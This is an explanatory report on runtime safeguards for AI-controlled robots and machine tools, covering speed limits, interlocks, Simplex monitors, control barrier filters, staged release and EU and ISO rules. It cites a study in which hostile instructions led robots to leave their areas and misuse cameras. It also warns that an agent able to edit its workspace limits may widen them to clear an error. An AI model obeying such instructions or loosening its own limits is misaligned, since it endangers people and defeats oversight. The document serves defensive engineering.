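### Harm without a collision

A program can pass a collision check, do exactly what its author intended, and still cause harm. For example, a mill can cut an illegal weapon part without hitting a clamp, and a liquid handler can prepare a dangerous dose with every tip and plate in the right place.

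The same applies when someone gives a robot hostile instructions. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests in which such instructions led robots to leave their assigned areas and misuse their cameras, both of which a robot can do without colliding with anything.

A simulation can detect some of these actions if someone writes a rule for them. It already calculates the robot's position, so it can report when the robot enters a forbidden room. Whether a camera may record in a permitted room depends on who is there and whether they have agreed, and the model of the room probably includes neither. A milling simulator calculates the shape of the finished part, but the shape alone may not show what the part is for. Cases like these need controls on who may request a job, and for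 what purpose, before anyone simulates the program.

### The value of an imperfect check

The check is still useful despite these gaps. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 programs start with a visible defect, and another 18 have only a hidden one. Checking and rewriting reduces the number of defective programs from 118 to 28, or by 76 percent, even assuming that rewriting introduces extra hidden defects.

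The check can also be cheap. The AI author's work on each of the seven approved robot programs cost between $4.29 and $8.22, or about $55 per program with the failed attempts included. (These figures leave out the cost of running the simulator.)

The benefit depends on what people do after a program passes. Suppose a shop's watched first run catches 90 percent of the remaining defects, visible or hidden, before they do damage:

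| Checks | Defective programs that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 118 |
| Simulation and rewriting | 28 |
| Watched first run | 12 |
| Both | 3 |

Adding simulation to the watched first run cuts the number from 12 to 3. But if the shop stops watching first runs because it now has a simulator, the number rises from 12 to 28. An agent that chooses new commands every time is a harder problem, because each of its runs is a first run.

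## Protection that stays active during execution

Nobody can watch every command from an agent that works through the night the way a machinist watches the first run of a new program. The equipment therefore needs limits, interlocks and monitors that act while it is moving, such as the collision avoidance in CNC controllers. Because these protections respond to what the machine is doing, they can prevent some harm that a simulation did not predict.

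### Limits, interlocks and stop buttons

The simplest layer is a fixed limit on speed, force or position. A robot's safety controller reads the joint angles and cuts power to the motors if the arm moves too fast or leaves its permitted space. The controller needs reliable sensors and correct limits, but it has no information about what is inside the permitted space, so the arm can knock over a beaker of acid without exceeding any limit. A force limit makes contact less harmful but can't prevent it, and the same is true of the force sensors on machine tools.

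Where people share a robot's workspace, a scanner can measure how far away they are. Suppose an arm moves at 1 meter per second, reacts after 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 0.6 seconds and 0.35 meters to stop. A person walking toward it at 1.6 meters per second covers 0.96 meters in that time, so the scanner has to detect the person at least 1.31 meters away. If the arm moves at 0.25 meters per second, the required distance falls to about 0.40 meters.

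A hard-wired interlock is a circuit that prevents a dangerous combination, such as a spindle turning while the door is open. Opening the door operates a switch that cuts the motor's power. The circuit uses no software, so neither a language model nor an attacker can override it with a command. But it responds only to its switch, so it won't stop the spindle if the door is closed and the vise is loose.

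An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger. If that person takes half a second to press the button, a robot moving at 1 meter per second travels half a meter before it starts to brake. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 therefore requires emergency stops to be a backup to other safeguards, "not a substitute for them." It does not require a stop button on machines where one would not reduce the risk.

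### The speed from which an axis can still stop

A fixed speed limit low enough to be safe beside a wall makes the machine slow everywhere. A better limit changes with the distance to the wall. As with a machine tool, an axis with speed v and braking rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so with a distance d remaining it can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

For a = 2 m/s² and d = 0.25 m, v² must not exceed 1, so the highest safe speed is 1 meter per second. This leaves no time for the controller to react. With a delay t, the condition becomes

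vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d,

and a delay of 0.1 seconds lowers the limit to 0.82 meters per second.

The calculation needs the true position of the wall and the true braking rate. Suppose the axis starts braking at 1 m/s with no delay, but the wall is 50 mm closer than the sensor indicates. The axis will hit it at about 0.45 m/s. It will hit at the same speed if the wall is in the right place but a heavy load reduces the braking rate from 2 to 1.6 m/s².

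The pairs of speed and distance that satisfy the condition form a **safe set**. Engineers use such sets both to decide when to take control away from the AI system and to correct its commands.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor switches control of the machine between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running.

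The trusted controller can be much less capable than the untrusted one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this difference in capability as fundamental to Simplex. For example, an AI system might sort a tray of vials, while the trusted controller can only stop the arm.

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Suppose the axis in the example is moving at 0.9 meters per second, 250 mm from the wall. It needs 203 mm to stop, so it is still safe. But if the next command holds that speed for 0.1 seconds, only 160 mm will remain, so the monitor has to reject that command and start braking now.

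This calculation uses the command and the machine's state, not the AI model's internals. A version called Black-Box Simplex can therefore supervise controllers whose internals are unavailable. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, cites it as a precedent for treating a capable AI component as untrusted at execution.

An alarm alone isn't enough, because protection during execution needs both a backup and a condition for switching to it (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026). Stopping is an adequate backup for many robot arms, but a reactor needs a controller that can bring it to a safe temperature, and someone has to establish the range of starting conditions from which that controller works.

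If the proven range is small, the monitor will interrupt the AI system unnecessarily. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by giving a mobile robot several trusted controllers and calculating the safe range for the current conditions. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults, and the method also protected it from a controller that had learned by imitation.

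### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter leaves the AI system in charge but corrects any command that would take the machine out of the safe set. Let u₀ be the AI system's command and h the remaining gap to an obstacle. The filter chooses the command u that makes

|u − u₀|² as small as possible, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The condition, known as a control barrier function constraint, limits how fast the gap can shrink, and the limit falls as the gap gets smaller. If α is 10 per second and the gap is 50 mm, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 meters per second. Suppose the AI system commands 0.8 meters per second toward the obstacle and 0.3 sideways. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, whereas a Simplex monitor might stop the arm completely.

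In this simple form, the filter assumes that the robot reaches any commanded speed at once, which is reasonable only for slow movements. For the axis that brakes at 2 m/s², it would allow a speed of 1 m/s until the wall was 100 mm away. The axis needs 250 mm to stop, so it would hit the wall at 0.77 m/s. A filter for a fast axis has to use the braking condition instead, with h = 2ad − v². At the edge of that safe set, the filter allows only full braking.

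Jäger and colleagues note that filters can also cause chattering, a rapid switching between commands. Another drawback is that filters check only the present movement. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) contrasts correcting one action with revising a whole plan. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar point about vehicles, which can avoid every obstacle and still use up the energy they need to finish their route.

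### Tests on robot arms

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter to a vision-language-action model, a learned policy that receives camera images and an instruction in words. The filter is called AEGIS but is unrelated to the laboratory rules of the same name. A separate vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle, and other software locates it in the images and encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). The filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second one around the gripper.

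The team ran 1,600 trials on a simulated arm, with everyday objects near the target or in the arm's way:

| Result | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Tasks completed, longest group only | 54.3% | 46.3% |

When the gripper could move but not rotate, the share of trials without a collision rose from 18.7 to 77.9 percent. The filter's calculation took 0.356 milliseconds per step, about one forty-seventh of the time the policy took to choose an action.

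This is a large improvement, but 31 percent of the trials with the filter still included a collision. A task counted as completed even if the arm hit something on the way. Given these averages, the share of trials that succeeded without a collision could be anywhere from 36 to 67.5 percent.

The paper proves that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids completely enclose both. In practice, the software sometimes chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. To remove stray measurements, the software discards the 20 percent of points farthest from the center, some of which may belong to the obstacle. The proof covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow or forearm can still hit something.

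The drop in success on the longest tasks may have a different cause. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the policy then fails to bring it back. They also tested the filter on a real arm in two tasks. The arm hit the obstacles without the filter and avoided them with it, but the paper gives no success rates.

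Later work tries to keep the filter from leaving the robot stuck. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds guidance back toward the task and reports better results than AEGIS on collisions, task success, and the two combined. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the constraints into the process that generates the actions. The method avoided collisions in 82.8 percent of trials and completed 81.6 percent of tasks on the same benchmark. A separate filter after this method would still make sense, because the built-in safeguard is part of the software it is supposed to restrain.

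Some checks apply to a language model's plan rather than the robot's movements. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which screens the user's request and then tests conditions between the robot's actions. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to turn general rules, such as avoiding hazardous areas, into precise conditions for the current scene. Ordinary software then checks the plan against those conditions. Such guards can catch a harmful request that involves no collision, but they can't check whether the arm will clear a clamp by 2 mm.

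### Layers that share a mistake

Two layers give much less protection if the same fault can defeat both. Suppose a planner misses one obstacle in 100, and so does the filter behind it. If their errors are independent, both miss one obstacle in 10,000. But if half of the planner's misses come from a dirty camera that the filter also uses, both miss about one in 200.

*Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends that layers use partly independent evidence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the problem. In RoboGuard's tests, both the planner and the guard used GPT-4o, so they may have misread some scenes in the same way.

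The digital twin can also be a shared source of error. If it records a clamp 20 mm from its real position, a bad path passes the simulation, and every step of that path passes a filter that takes the clamp's position from the twin. Laser scanners and contact switches are unaffected because they don't rely on the twin's data.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that a filter should take precedence over limits calculated in a simulation, because its correction is "independent of model accuracy." That claim is too strong, because although a filter may not need a digital twin, it still needs the braking rate and the distance to the wall. When a filter and a simulated limit disagree, applying the stricter of the two is usually safer, as long as some safe command satisfies both.

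The AI system also must not be able to change the limits. An agent that can edit the permitted workspace may enlarge it to clear an error message, just as an operator may switch off a collision alarm. The safest arrangement is to store the limits in a separate controller that the agent cannot write to.

### Releasing a program in stages

These layers let operators try out an AI-written program much as a machinist proves out G-code. Approval covers one version of the program and one measured setup, and it lapses if either changes.

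The first run is slow so that the arm can stop in a shorter distance. The arm that needed 0.35 meters to stop from 1 meter per second needs 0.0125 meters from 0.1 meters per second. The operator can then raise the speed in steps, since a slow run may not reveal problems that appear at full speed, such as a swinging cable or a spilling liquid.

During each run, software compares the measured motion with the simulated one. Suppose a robot normally stays within 2 mm of its predicted path, and the nearest obstacle is 10 mm away from that path. The software might stop the robot when the difference reaches 4 mm. Whether this is early enough depends on how much further the robot drifts while it stops:

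difference at the alarm + further drift ≤ available gap.

If the robot drifts sideways by a tenth of the distance it travels, reacts in 20 milliseconds and brakes at 2 m/s², the results are:

| Speed | Distance to stop | Total drift | Within 10 mm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 4.5 mm | 4.5 mm | Yes |
| 0.4 m/s | 48 mm | 8.8 mm | Yes |
| 0.5 m/s | 72.5 mm | 11.3 mm | No |

The operator therefore has to keep the speed at 0.4 meters per second or set the alarm at a smaller difference. An alarm set below 2 mm would stop the robot during normal operation.

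Quantities other than position are also worth comparing. A gripper that closes to less than the width of a vial is probably empty. A liquid handler that puts 100 microliters of water in each of 96 wells should add 9.6 grams to the plate, so a scale can detect a missing row. However, the scale would not detect the wrong liquid if its weight were correct.

Engineers can't slow a chemical reaction in the same way, but they can connect a new PLC program to the live sensors and not to the valves, then compare its outputs with those of the old program. This is safe, but it doesn't show how the plant would respond to the new outputs. The next stage might give the new program control of one valve within a narrow range, with the old program as the fallback.

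When an agent keeps choosing new commands, engineers have to approve a range of actions instead of a fixed program. They could start with a small workspace and a low speed and increase both as evidence accumulates. Good results in the small workspace are weak evidence about obstacles outside it, so each increase needs its own trials.

### What robot-safety standards ask for

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was published in a new edition in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, while Part 2 covers complete robot applications and cells, from integration to decommissioning (ISO, 2025).

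The new edition of Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, according to The Robot Report. The cybersecurity requirements matter more when an AI agent can send commands over a network.

Part 2 of ISO 10218 now includes the rules for robots that work beside people. IBF Solutions lists three methods: guiding the robot by hand, monitoring its speed and distance from people, and limiting its power and force. The standard also has a mode for manual operation at reduced speed, which would suit the slow first run of an AI-written program. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot controller maker KEBA, Christian Leng welcomes how the new edition handles speeds in this mode.

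The standard has a limited scope. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* lists surgery, healthcare and space robots as examples of non-industrial uses. SafeGate draws on two other standards, ISO 13482 and ISO 12100.

### European law on machines and AI

The European Union is replacing its machinery directive of 2006 with the Machinery Regulation, and in 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These are the main dates:

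| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include some safety components in water and energy supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in other regulated products, and the deadline for new AI requirements for machinery |

The Machinery Regulation already has several rules that fit the layers described above. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its "defined task and movement space." Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command.

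The regulation also requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to record changes to that software. These records would help a company tie an approval to one software version. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for this and a related requirement to be postponed, because the relevant standards were not due until late 2026. The amendment that followed in July postponed neither requirement.

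If machine learning with self-evolving behavior performs a safety function, the manufacturer has to involve an outside assessment body. As Cristal Standards (2025) points out, the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving," so it is unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts. A manufacturer can avoid the question by using conventional software for the safety functions, which also makes them easier to verify.

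The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, criticize the delay. In their example, a forklift's AI system fails to recognize a person, the emergency brake never engages, and the forklift keeps no record that could explain why. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full, but agrees that much depends on what the Commission writes.

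It is also uncertain whether a language model that writes robot commands will count as high-risk. Under the new definition, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. According to the amendment's introduction, AI intended solely for automation doesn't fulfill a safety function, which seems to exclude a model that only writes commands. But a wrong command to a large robot can endanger someone, so the second part of the definition might still include the model. A manufacturer would have a stronger case for exclusion if independent limits and interlocks kept people safe whatever the model wrote.
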